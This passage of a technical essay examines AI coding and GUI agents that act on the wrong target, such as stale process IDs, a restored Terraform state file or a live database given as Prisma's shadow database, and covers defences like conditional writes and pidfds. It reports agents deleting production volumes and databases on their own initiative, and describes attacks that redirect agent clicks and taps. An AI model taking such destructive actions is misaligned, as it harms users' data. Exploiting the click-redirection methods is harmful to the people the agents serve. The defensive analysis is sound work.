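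Crane also lost access to the volume's backups and had to restore a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms the request, the production volume and the token's access to everything in the account. Crane is the source for the events before the request, including the staging task and the credential problem.

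The evidence for the agent's reason is weaker still. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume ID was shared between environments. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the conversation and in answer to an accusing question. It has no record of the computation that produced the request, so the explanation may be plausible without being true. The text the model wrote just before the request would be better evidence. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds.”* also warned readers that part of the story came from the chatbot.

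Press reports added to the uncertainty. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) states that the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post contains no such instruction, and Crane says the agent acted entirely on its own initiative.

The guess attributed to the agent would be easy to make. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it appears in one environment. A developer changes the mount path, the place where a program finds the storage, for one volume instance at a time, but deletion applies to the volume itself. If PocketOS had the same volume in both environments, which nobody has established, deleting it would have removed production's data along with staging's. The ID may instead have belonged to a production volume that the agent mistook for a staging one, in which case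 the agent chose the wrong object.

Under both interpretations, the ID referred to one volume throughout, and Railway deleted that volume. A check that the ID still referred to the same volume would have passed.

Crane had created the token only to manage domain names. A token limited to that task would have blocked the deletion, whatever the agent believed. Crane complains that Railway's tokens can't be narrowed. Abdelwahab replies that customers can restrict a token to one project, or to one environment within it, though he concedes that Railway did not make this option obvious. A staging-only token should have stopped the request if the volume belonged to production alone. If both environments shared the volume, the outcome would have depended on how Railway applies environment limits to shared volumes.

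Railway has since made deletions through its programming interface reversible for 48 hours, as deletions on its website already were. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) links this change to the incident. An agent can still delete the wrong volume, but the volume's owner has two days to notice and undo the deletion.

### A wrong map of what belongs to what

Many tools take their targets from a file that lists what they manage. Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, keeps such a list in a state file. If someone runs `terraform destroy` without naming particular resources, Terraform deletes everything on the list, including anything listed by mistake.

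On 26 February 2026, this destroyed the live infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the operator, Grigorev, writes that he had asked Claude Code to set up a second website in the same Terraform project. He says Claude advised keeping the two separate, but he wanted to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month.

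Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process, and told the agent to find the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.

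The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. It then said it would finish with `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this reasonable and let it run the command, which deleted the database, the network, the servers and the load balancers, as well as the automatic snapshots he had counted on as backups. About a day later, Amazon restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, from a snapshot that he could not see.

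News summaries of this incident leave out important detail. Fortune (2026) attributes it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion happened because the old state file came back. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the agent runs the command so that it can set things up properly afterwards, whereas Grigorev quotes the agent as choosing a simpler way to clean up. His account is the best available, and he blames himself freely, but he is only one source and admits that he did not notice the swap of the state files at the time.

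The old state file accurately described production, but it was the wrong list to use for removing duplicates. Every identifier in it still referred to its original resource, so checking each one would have found nothing wrong.

The case partly resembles reuse because the state file's path stayed the same while its contents changed, much as a deployment link switches from one release to another. Before the agent swapped the files, the same command would have used the newer list, which covered what Terraform had just created. The case differs from reuse because the agent made the swap itself and none of the cloud resources exchanged identifiers.

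Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan and runs destructive commands himself. He also keeps the state file in shared storage, which makes it less likely to be missing, and has turned on deletion protection, which works even if the file is wrong. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with him, prioritizes limiting access over trying to block every dangerous command. He was considering a separate Amazon account for the new website, which would fit that advice because credentials for that account could not delete the course platform, whatever a state file listed.

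A smaller file can cause the same problem. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes an agent that was asked to change one field and caused the loss of 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, which stores settings such as the database address, pointed to production, and the tool did not check whether that was correct.

### A plain mistake in choosing

Sometimes the agent supplies the wrong object even though nothing is out of date or broader than expected. The agent that emails the wrong Alex makes this mistake. In late July 2026 a developer reported a more serious case on Reddit, involving Claude Opus 5 and a live database hosted by Supabase.

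The command came from Prisma, a set of tools for managing an application's database. Developers change a database's structure through migrations, which are files of instructions that run in order. Prisma can work out what structure a folder of migrations should produce by running them in a *shadow database*, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes as a second, temporary database. Prisma empties this database before each run, and the user can supply its address with the `--shadow-database-url` option.

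*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the incident. It reports that the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the structure on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a structure, and gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated folder of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two of them disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The database belonged to a personal project, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of its content.

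AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) gives the same cause, but both accounts go back to the developer's Reddit post, so it is not independent confirmation. The mechanism is well established. Madden, who writes for Prisma, confirms that the tool wipes a shadow database without asking. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, Railway support forum user azarapersi reports losing a production database through the same option and mentions no agent.

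It is unclear whether the agent confused two databases or misunderstood the option. A model could easily take a command named `diff` for a harmless comparison. Either way, the address referred to the live database before, during and after the command, and the agent mistakenly used it for an option that requires a disposable database.

Madden argues that such disasters are failures of tools more than of agents, and that warnings are a poor remedy because agents tend to bypass those that block their goal. Prisma's new version has no shadow database, so there is no field for the wrong address. Madden is promoting his company's product, but the forum user's loss supports his point that the option was a trap for people too. Antipov puts more weight on the agent's unrestricted access to the live database. Either change would have prevented this loss. Madden acknowledges that removing the shadow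 database would not stop an agent from opening its own connection and deleting the tables directly, which restricted access would prevent.

Another widely reported loss cannot be classified because its cause is not established. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a developer's claim in September 2026 that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer available. A bad pattern, a wrong directory or a changed link could each produce that result.

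### Would a reference to the intended instance have helped?

The agent or its runtime could have avoided the problem of the recycled process number by holding a reference that could never be reassigned to another object and using it for the operation. This would also have prevented the pattern errors, because the command would have named one process instead of searching for several. An ordinary process number, fresh from the operating system, would have been enough to prevent the pattern errors.

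For the other cases, the answer depends on where the agent went wrong. A reference keeps an operation on the object somebody chose, so it cannot correct a bad choice or reduce its consequences. The table leaves out the September file deletion because its cause is unknown.

| Case | What went wrong | Would a reference bound to the intended instance have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| `kill 4182` after the server has crashed (hypothetical) | The number passed to another process | Yes. The reference would have failed once the server was gone. |
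| OpenClaw cleanup, CVE-2026-27486 | A pattern matched processes that OpenClaw had not started | Yes, if the cleanup had used references to its own processes instead of searching. |
| OpenClaw `!stop`, CVE-2026-35667 | OpenClaw killed the right process too abruptly | No. The target was already correct. |
| Copilot CLI | A broad command also matched the agent's own host process | Yes, if the agent had used a reference to the application instead of a broad match. |
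| PocketOS | The agent apparently misjudged what the deletion would affect | No. The ID denoted exactly one volume, and Railway deleted that volume. A token with narrower permission would have helped. |
| DataTalks.Club | The agent restored a state file that listed live infrastructure | Only if it had confined the deletion to references recorded when Terraform created the duplicates. References to the resources in the restored file would have led to production just as reliably. |
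| Supabase | The agent gave the live database's address where Prisma needed a disposable database | No. A permanent reference to the live database would have been just as wrong in that option. Restricted access, or a tool without the option, would have helped. |

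## Checking that the target is still the same one

Before an agent runs `kill 4182`, it can look up which process has that number. A sound check moves t1, the time from which the agent's knowledge dates, to the moment of the check. Reuse can then cause harm only if the number passes to another process between the check and the signal. A check is unsound if it relies on something the old and new processes have in common.

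### How long the gap lasts

The *time-of-check to time-of-use gap*, or TOCTOU gap, is the interval between checking something and acting on it, during which it can change. In the classic case, a program checks a file's permissions and then opens the same path, but an attacker may have put a different file there in between. The gap usually lasts a tiny fraction of a second in an ordinary program, but it is longer for an agent because the model has to read the result of the check and then write the next command.

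*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between screenshot and click as Claude Opus 4.6 operated an Ubuntu desktop. Over ten tasks, the interval averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. On Android phones, *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured averages between 4.18 and 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. These figures cover a single step, whereas a process number may stay in a transcript for hours.

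### Possible races in office tasks

Programmers call such a situation a race, because the outcome depends on which event comes first. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for races in everyday agent tasks in *Mind the Gap*, which is unrelated to the other paper with that main title. Their test set, TOCTOU-Bench, builds on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. They removed the tasks that test resistance to malicious instructions and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. They then read the correct sequence of tool calls for each task and labelled the task vulnerable if a later call relied on something an earlier call had read, which was true of 56 tasks. Reading a calendar and then booking a free hour would count as vulnerable, since somebody else could take the hour in between.

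The label means that a change at the wrong moment could do harm. The researchers assigned it without staging any attacks, so 56 of 66 is not a failure rate. It also doesn't measure how often a calendar or an inbox changes in the seconds between two calls. Most of these races involve changes to content rather than identity, because a calendar with a new entry is still the same calendar.

Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. One rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The researchers suggest the effect was small because the requests were too explicit to leave the planner much choice.

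Another defence is a monitor that uses GPT-4o to read the descriptions of the available tools in advance and mark every pair in which one call could check something the other relies on. The runtime then stops the agent before it completes a marked pair. The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference sequences, but only 14% in the sequences the agent planned itself. It used only the tool descriptions, whereas the people who labelled the tasks also considered what the user had asked for.

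The remaining defence fuses two calls into one tool, so the model doesn't have to run between them. This removes most of the gap between the calls, which fell from an average of 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the Slack tasks. The paper calls the fused operation atomic, meaning indivisible, but it still consists of two calls with a short interval between them.

With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labels, under which 55 of 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable. It probably counts only what the monitor detected, since a monitor that finds 14% of the 55 vulnerable plans would flag about eight, which is 12% of 66. In that case, the improvement is about three tasks, measured by a monitor that misses most vulnerable plans, so the shorter gap is the more convincing result.

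Research on the subject is still sparse. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by the kind of protection they study and placed only two, TOCTOU-Bench and a study of web-browsing agents, under time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). That count leaves out the phone and desktop studies.

### Clicks that land on something else

Agents that click give the clearest evidence of wrong-target actions, because researchers can observe which button received the click. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages of its own and five real websites. It defines a failure as an action that refers to one thing when the agent looks at the page and to another when the browser performs it. The definition of failure for identifier reuse has the same form.

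On one test page, the agent has to press a button to read an article, but a subscription pop-up covers the button before the click arrives. On another, a ticket costs $500 when the agent checks the price and $700 when it buys, above the $600 limit in its instructions. Other pages use a password or a puzzle that expires while the model is processing.

All ten agents failed some of the tests, and seven failed all fourteen. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed every test in which something moved or covered the target. They click by naming an element of the page instead of giving screen coordinates, so the click follows the element if it moves and usually fails if the element has gone. This way of clicking is what protected them, because Midscene, which also reads the structure of the page but clicks by coordinates, failed every test.

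All ten agents failed the price and expiry tests, but those failures are not wrong-target actions in the sense used here. The agent that pays 700 dollars presses the button it meant to press but relies on an outdated price. If only clicks on the wrong thing count, seven of the ten agents failed.

As a defence, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model was working out its next action. Immediately before the action, the runtime cancelled it if any changes had been recorded. They tested this on one agent, running each of the fourteen cases ten times. Every case produced a failure without the defence, and none did with it. Warning the agent in its instructions to watch for page changes made no measurable difference.

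The defence left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last look at the record and the click. To estimate the risk, the researchers assumed that planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds. An attacker who schedules one page change in advance can then hit a remaining gap of w seconds with a probability of at most

w / (b − a).

For a planning time between 10 and 15 seconds, the theoretical maximum success rate is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In practice, one way of timing the change succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials and another in 3 of 1,000, about a tenth of that maximum.

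The defence also cancels actions unnecessarily, because it counts a refreshed advertisement as a change. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they do not report how often it happens. They measured only the added delay, which was under 0.05 seconds per step. On a busy news site, frequent unnecessary cancellations could make the defence unusable.

A phone agent can tap the wrong target even without an attacker. In an example from Qian and colleagues, an agent decides to send a message, a call comes in while the model is processing, and the tap answers the call. Android delivers a tap to whatever is at its coordinates, and the agents cannot specify which app should receive it.

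A malicious app can cause the same error deliberately. It shows a harmless button, waits until the agent has looked at the screen, and then brings another app to the front so that the tap lands on "purchase". The malicious app needs no sensitive permissions. In tests, redirecting a single tap worked every time on all six agents.

Longer attacks sometimes require the agent to accept a confirmation dialog, which gives it a second chance to notice the change. Agents accepted an unexpected dialog about deleting files in only 1 of 60 trials. They accepted it in 34 of 60 when the malicious app had first told them that the cache was full and needed cleaning. Only one agent went from 0% to 100%, though the paper's introduction describes the overall result that way.

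Xu's desktop attack keeps a window hidden while the agent takes its screenshot, then raises the window over the "Place Order" button. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the false window in all 45 trials and GPT-4o in 57.8% of them. Qwen3.6-plus never did, but only because its clicks landed slightly too low, and an attacker could move the window to match. The attacker must already be able to run programs in the user's session, which would allow plenty of harm without an agent. The success rates show that the delay between screenshot and click is long enough to exploit, but they don't measure how often attackers exploit it.

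Xu also tested a check that takes a new screenshot just before the click and compares the area around the target, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. In tests with Claude, the check stopped all 180 attacks that used visible windows, raised no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, and took less than a tenth of a second. It stopped only one of 45 attacks that placed a transparent layer over the web page, and that one by chance, because the layer didn't change the screenshot. A matching screenshot, like the matching fingerprint of an empty log file, doesn't prove that the target is still the same one.

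An agent can click the wrong target even when the screen hasn't changed. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a page on which a button labelled "Enter the blog" lay exactly over a hidden payment form. OpenAI's Operator agent clicked the button and submitted the form. Checking the screen again before the click would have shown the same button. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) proposes checking both the image at the click position and the agent's stated reason for clicking. This check is meant for cases where the agent misreads the screen from the outset.

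### Four checks on process 4182

Suppose the development server starts at 9:00 as process 4182 and later crashes. At 9:40, Linux assigns the same number to the developer's database. The agent's goal is still to stop the server.

The weakest check tests only whether any process has the number. It failed in Overstreet's memory program and OpenClaw's locks. When the runtime sends signal 0 to 4182, the check passes because the database is running under that number. The check adds no protection before a `kill` command, since `kill` would only return a harmless error if no process had the number.

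A better check compares the process's current command line, which Linux exposes in `/proc/4182/cmdline`, with the one used to start the server. If the server started as `node server.js` and the command line is now `postgres`, the runtime can refuse to send the signal. But this check can't distinguish two projects' servers if both run as `node server.js`, just as Overstreet's patch can't distinguish two Claude sessions. It can also reject the right process, because some programs change their own command line while running.

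The start time is much stronger evidence. Linux records it in `/proc/4182/stat` as the time since boot, normally in hundredths of a second. For two processes to have the same number and start time, the kernel would have to go through all 32,768 numbers in the default range within a hundredth of a second. The number and start time together therefore identify one process until the machine restarts. The clock then begins again from zero, so a runtime that keeps its records across restarts should also compare the boot ID, a random value that Linux generates at each boot.

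The runtime has to record the start time when it launches the server. If the agent first looks it up at 9:45, it gets the database's start time, and every later comparison will match.

A *generation counter* is a number that a system stores with an identifier and increases each time it reuses that identifier. Linux doesn't keep one for ordinary process numbers, but a runtime can keep one in its own list of jobs. Suppose the server is job 7, generation 3. If the runtime later gives job number 7 to another program, it increases the generation to 4. A request to stop "job 7, generation 3" then fails, regardless of the new program's name or start time. Some file systems keep such a counter for inode numbers, so that software doesn't mistake a new file for a deleted one that had the same number.

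| Check | The database now has the identifier | Another project's `node server.js` now has it |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything running under it? | Passes, wrongly | Passes, wrongly |
| Does the command line match? | Stops the action | Passes, wrongly |
| Does the start time match the one recorded at launch? | Stops the action | Stops the action |
| Does the generation counter match? | Stops the action | Stops the action, unless the counter has wrapped around |

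### Values that change and change back

A comparison can miss a change even when it checks the right value, because the value may have changed and then changed back. Programmers call this the *ABA problem*. Suppose the deployment link `current` points to release 41 when an agent inspects it. Someone deploys release 42, which alters the database, then switches the link back to 41 because of a fault. The agent checks again, finds 41, and wrongly concludes that nothing has changed.

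The name comes from programs in which several threads share memory. Imagine a list of free memory blocks in the order A, B, C. A thread that wants a block reads that A is first and B is next. It will then run an instruction that makes B the first free block, but only if A is still first. Before it does, another thread takes A, takes B, and returns A. The list now contains only A and C, and the other thread is using B. When the first thread runs its instruction, A is first, so the processor puts B at the head of the list. The next thread that requests memory gets B, and two threads then write to the same block.

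The processor compared and changed the list in one indivisible step. The error still arose because "A is first" was true for a different reason than before. With a generation counter, the list would have started as "A, generation 6" and returned as "A, generation 8", so the comparison would have failed.

Counters have a limited number of digits, so they too eventually repeat. A counter with k bits has 2^k values. If a system reuses an identifier u times a second, the counter returns to the same value after

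2^k / u seconds.

For an identifier that the system reuses ten times a second, this gives:

| Size of the counter | Number of values | Time until it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 26 seconds |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion | about 13.6 years |
| 64 bits | about 1.8 × 10^19 | about 58 billion years |

An 8-bit counter may be enough for a thread that holds a reference for a few microseconds, but an agent may hold a reference overnight. By morning the counter has wrapped around more than a thousand times, and an old reference matches by chance about once in 256 attempts. A designer can avoid this by using a larger counter or permanently retiring an identifier when its counter reaches the maximum. Process IDs under Linux's default limit behave much like a single 15-bit counter that all processes share.

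A counter also repeats values if it restarts. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a layer through which several agents edit the same files. Each file has a version counter that starts at 1 and rises with every write. An agent gets the current number when it reads the file and must supply it when it writes, and STORM rejects the write if the number is out of date. This protects edits to an existing file. But if such a system restarted the counter at 1 when a file was deleted and recreated, an agent that had read version 1 of the old file could overwrite the new one.

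### Why a separate check leaves a gap

Suppose the runtime checks that process 4182 still has the same start time, then sends the signal. The server can exit after the check, and the kernel can give its number to another process before the signal arrives.

The likelihood depends on how close together the two steps are. On a machine that starts 50 processes a second, a gap of 5 milliseconds lets the kernel issue on average a quarter of a number. With the default range, the chance that it reaches 4182 in that time is about

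0.25 / 32,768, or 1 in 131,000,

and the server would have to exit within the same 5 milliseconds. If the agent instead makes the check in one tool call and sends the signal in another, 6.5 seconds later, the kernel issues about 325 numbers in between. The chance of reaching 4182 rises to about 1%, again only if the server exits in time. A runtime that puts the check and the signal into a single tool call therefore removes nearly all the accidental risk.

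Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect with database records in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*. Their test covers sixteen operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file that nothing refers to any more. In one experiment, they forced another program's change to happen between the check and the write. With or without the check, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe. That percentage follows from the design of the test, in which five of the eleven conditions contained a harmful change.

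In a second experiment, the other programs made changes at random times, with up to sixteen programs each making 20 changes a second. Under one heavy load, unchecked writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts. Checking immediately before the write reduced the rate to at most 0.2% across all the loads. This check is nearly as good as a perfect one against accidental changes, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can control the timing.

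A check can also return outdated information. Large online services often keep several copies of their data, and a change takes time to reach all of them. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists this as one way tool calls fail, where an operation succeeds but a read to verify it still returns the old state. An agent that checks a lagging copy may find a record that somebody has already deleted.

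### Letting the service compare and act in one step

A *conditional operation* removes the gap between the check and the change by having the service do both in one indivisible step. The request includes the state the agent expects, and the service makes the change only if this matches the current state. Otherwise, it returns an error. For example, the runtime can ask a database to update record 812 "where the version is 17", and the update affects no records if the version has changed.

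Web services can offer the same protection through HTTP. When a client reads a resource, the server can send an entity tag, a short label for the current version. The client returns the tag in an `If-Match` header when it requests a change, and the server rejects the request if the tag no longer matches. The server decides how to create the tags. If it computes them from the content alone, a new file with identical content passes the check, as with any content digest.

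Google Cloud Storage, a service that stores files under names, assigns a new generation number each time somebody writes a file. A request to replace or delete a file can require a specific generation. Requiring generation 0 means that no file may exist under the name, which prevents an agent from overwriting a file it didn't know about.

Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, gives each object a name, a version number and a unique ID. The version number changes whenever the object changes, but the unique ID stays the same until the object is deleted. A new object with the same name gets a different ID. A request to delete an object by name can include the expected unique ID, the expected version or both.

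Suppose an agent wants to delete a job called `nightly-report`. At 10:00 it reads the job's details, which include the unique ID 7c1e (shortened here) and the version 5120. At 10:03 a colleague deletes the job and creates a new one with the same name, which gets the ID b94a and the version 5188. At 10:05 the agent sends its delete request.

If the request contains only the name, Kubernetes deletes the colleague's new job. If it also contains the original job's ID, 7c1e, Kubernetes rejects the request because the new job's ID is b94a. A request with the original job's version number, 5120, fails too. Kubernetes normally takes version numbers from a counter that all objects share, so a new object doesn't get an old number.

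The version check would be less reliable in a service that starts every record at version 1, because the ABA problem could recur. If the agent had read version 1 of the old job and the new job was also at version 1, the numbers would match and the service would delete the wrong job.

A version check can also block a correct action. Suppose the colleague does nothing, but at 10:03 Kubernetes updates the original job's status, which changes the job's version to 5131. A version check would then block the deletion, even though the job is still the one the agent meant to delete. A check of the unique ID would allow it.

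| What happened before the deletion | Name only | Version counted separately for each record | Version from a shared counter | Unique ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deletes the right job | Deletes the right job | Deletes the right job | Deletes the right job |
| The job's status changed | Deletes the right job | Refuses | Refuses | Deletes the right job |
| A new job replaced it under the same name | Deletes the wrong job | Deletes the wrong job if the version numbers coincide | Refuses | Refuses |

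The best check depends on why the agent is acting. If the user asked it to remove this particular job, the unique ID is enough. If the agent is removing the job because it has failed, the request should also include the version, in case the job's status has changed.

A unique ID also makes it safe to repeat a request. *Verified Tool Calls* describes timeouts in which a service carries out an operation but the reply never arrives. An agent that has deleted `nightly-report` by name may then try again. If the colleague has since created a new job with the same name, the second attempt deletes it. If the request uses the unique ID instead, the second attempt fails without deleting the new job.

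### Who supplies the version, and what it should cover

The runtime can record the version or ID when it passes a tool's output to the model, or it can let the model copy the value into its next request. Zheng and colleagues compared the two methods on 3,456 actions proposed by three small open models. They found that 4.9% of the decisions led to an unsafe write when the models supplied the version, compared with none when the runtime supplied it.

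The unsafe writes happened when a model miscopied the version number and the wrong number matched the record's new version. For example, a model reads version 17 but writes 18. Meanwhile another program changes the record, which raises its version to 18, and the check passes. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly and stayed at or below 1.1%. Larger models may do better still, but the runtime already has the correct value and doesn't need the model's copy. Liu and colleagues propose a runtime that records the source of every tool result, and that record would be a natural place to store the version or unique ID.

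In Zheng and colleagues' forced tests, even with the correct version, the check blocked 80% of the actions where the intervening change was harmless, such as an update to an audit field. They also tried stating the actual conditions for the action, for example that a snapshot has passed validation and is still unpublished. The database tested these conditions in the same step as the write. This blocked none of the harmless cases and allowed no unsafe writes among the conditions the researchers had planned for.

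However, it failed on all five additional hazards that the stated conditions did not mention. The version check caught three of these but missed the other two because the change was in a different table and left the record's version unchanged. This can also happen when someone revokes an approval.

One missed hazard was a new reference to the file from another table. Adding the condition "and nothing refers to this file" to the delete request prevented the deletion when the reference was already in place. When the deletion overlapped with the creation of the reference, the check failed in all 100 trials because the database had evaluated the condition before the new reference became visible. The deletions became safe only when both programs had to lock the file's record before doing anything else. A conditional operation therefore protects only what the service checks within the indivisible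 step.

None of these tests replaced a record with a new one under the same ID. They show how well conditional writes handle changed content. The argument for unique IDs is based on how the services work, not on experiments with agents.

The error message also affects whether an agent retries a blocked action. Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 actions that had become unsafe and recorded what the models did next. When the message reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models repeated the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. When it included the current state, the rate fell to 26.6%. Also stating that a condition for the action no longer held lowered the rate to 5.2%, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6%. The service would have blocked the repeated attempts too, so the better messages mainly reduced wasted effort. STORM similarly returns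 the file's current content along with the changes since the agent last read it.

### Where no condition is available

Many of the operations that agents use most have no conditional form. A mouse click, for example, carries only coordinates. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept a click together with a description of the intended element and perform the click only if that element is still there. Browsers don't yet offer this.

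*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares the terminal coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code's editing tool rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent read it, while the editing tools of the other two overwrite the change. In all three agents, a write through the shell overwrites the change.

In tests with real models, the other program's edit survived in all 99 valid runs, because the models reread the file or only added text at the end. Zero failures in 99 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. Even when a model rereads the file, another program can change it before the model writes.

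The `kill` command has no field for a start time or a generation. The runtime can compare the start time a millisecond before sending the signal, but it can't have the kernel make the comparison. As long as the runtime identifies the process only by process ID 4182, that ID could be reassigned between the check and the signal.

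## References that stay attached to one object

Even if a program checks process 4182 before running `kill 4182`, the signal can reach a different process, because the kernel looks up the number again when it delivers the signal. A program can avoid this second lookup by having the operating system find the object once and return a *handle*, a reference that always refers to the object it was issued for. If that object is gone, an operation through the handle fails or does nothing, even if something else now has the old number or path.

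### Open files and directories

The most familiar handle is a file descriptor, the small integer that a program receives when it opens a file. The kernel follows the path once, during the `open` call, and records the file it found in a table of open files. The descriptor refers to that record. According to the Linux manual page *open(2)*, the reference doesn't change if somebody later removes the path or makes it lead to a different file.

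A file descriptor can distinguish the two empty log files that had the same digest and, at different times, the same path. The runtime opens the first job's log and receives descriptor 5. A build step then deletes this log, and a second job creates its own at the same path. If the runtime now adds a line through descriptor 5, the line goes into the first job's log, which no longer has a name but still exists while a program has it open, and the second job's log doesn't change.

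A program can read, write or empty a file through its descriptor. On Linux it can't delete the file that way, because deletion removes a name from a directory, so the call needs the name. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, has a deletion call that takes both a name and a descriptor and fails if they no longer refer to the same file.

Sometimes the user doesn't want the reference to stay with the old file. When an editor saves a document by renaming a new file over the old one, a descriptor opened before the save still refers to the old file, and anything the runtime writes there is lost once the last program closes it. If the user thinks of it as the same document after each save, the path is the better identifier, and the runtime should reopen it for each edit.

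A program can also open a directory and look up names from there instead of from the top of the file system, which helps against redirected paths. In the deployment example, `current` leads to `releases/41` when the agent inspects the configuration. If the runtime opens `current` then, it holds a descriptor for release 41's directory. After the switch to release 42, a request to delete `config` relative to that descriptor removes the file the agent inspected and leaves the live configuration in place. The protection covers only the part of the path that the runtime has already resolved. The kernel still looks up `config` by name, so it would delete a new file that someone had put under that name in `releases/41`.

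### Stopping process 4182 through a pidfd

Linux has a similar handle for processes, the *process file descriptor* or pidfd. The abbreviation is slightly misleading, and one participant in a discussion that accompanies Linux man-pages' *pidfd_open.2* proposed "process FD" because the descriptors refer to processes, not process IDs.

Suppose the runtime starts the development server at 9:00 and asks the kernel for a pidfd for the new process. The server gets process ID 4182, and the runtime stores the pidfd, descriptor 7, in its list of jobs. At 9:30 the server crashes. If the runtime is monitoring descriptor 7, it is notified immediately. At 9:31 it collects the exit status, which frees the process ID, and at 9:40 Linux gives 4182 to the developer's database.

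At 10:00 the agent asks the runtime to stop the server. The runtime calls `pidfd_send_signal` with descriptor 7 and the signal TERM. The kernel follows the descriptor to its record of the server, finds that the process is gone, and returns the error ESRCH ("no such process"). It never looks up process ID 4182, so the signal cannot reach the database.

| Time | What has happened | Effect of `kill 4182` | Effect of a signal through descriptor 7 |
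|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The server is running | Stops the server | Stops the server |
| 9:30 | The server has crashed, and the runtime has not collected its exit status | None, but the call reports success | None, but the call reports success |
| 9:31 | The runtime has collected the exit status | Error | Error |
| 9:40 | The database has the number 4182 | Stops the database | Error |

The second row follows from the wording of *pidfd_send_signal(2)* in the Linux man-pages, which reserves ESRCH for a process that has "terminated and been waited on". A successful call therefore doesn't prove that the signal stopped anything. To report how the server ended, the runtime has to check its exit status.

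This works only if the runtime starts the server itself. If the agent types `node server.js &` into a shell, the runtime's pidfd refers to the shell, not the server. The runtime therefore needs a separate tool for starting long-running programs. Development servers also tend to start helper processes, which can keep running if the runtime stops only the first process. Since Linux 6.9, a program that holds a pidfd for the leader of a process group can signal the whole group.

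Programs can also pass a pidfd to each other. systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, uses this in its log. Brauner (2025) points out in *pidfs* that the process may have exited before the pidfd arrives. By then, its process number might belong to an unrelated program, and if the log relied on that number, it would record the wrong program's details. The pidfd would still refer to the original process.

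### When the runtime has only a number

A program can also get a pidfd for a process that is already running by calling `pidfd_open` with the process number. The kernel resolves the number at the time of the call, so the pidfd can refer to the wrong process if the number has been reused. If the runtime opens a pidfd for 4182 at 9:45, it gets a stable reference to the database. In one respect this is worse than using the number, because the reference stays with the database for as long as the runtime keeps it, and every later operation through it also reaches the wrong process.

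According to the Linux man page *pidfd_open(2)*, a program can safely use `pidfd_open` on its own child as long as nothing has released the child's process ID. If the program can't be sure of that, it should request the pidfd when it creates the child. Linux has supported this since version 5.2, and Corbet (2026) writes in *As ye clone(), so shall ye AUTOREAP* that it gives the parent a handle "from the outset".

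A runtime that has lost its handle can still recover one safely if it recorded the server's start time at launch. It has to work in the right order, opening the pidfd for 4182 first and comparing the start time of the process now listed under 4182 second. Suppose the start time matches. Then

b(4182, launch) = b(4182, comparison) = the server.

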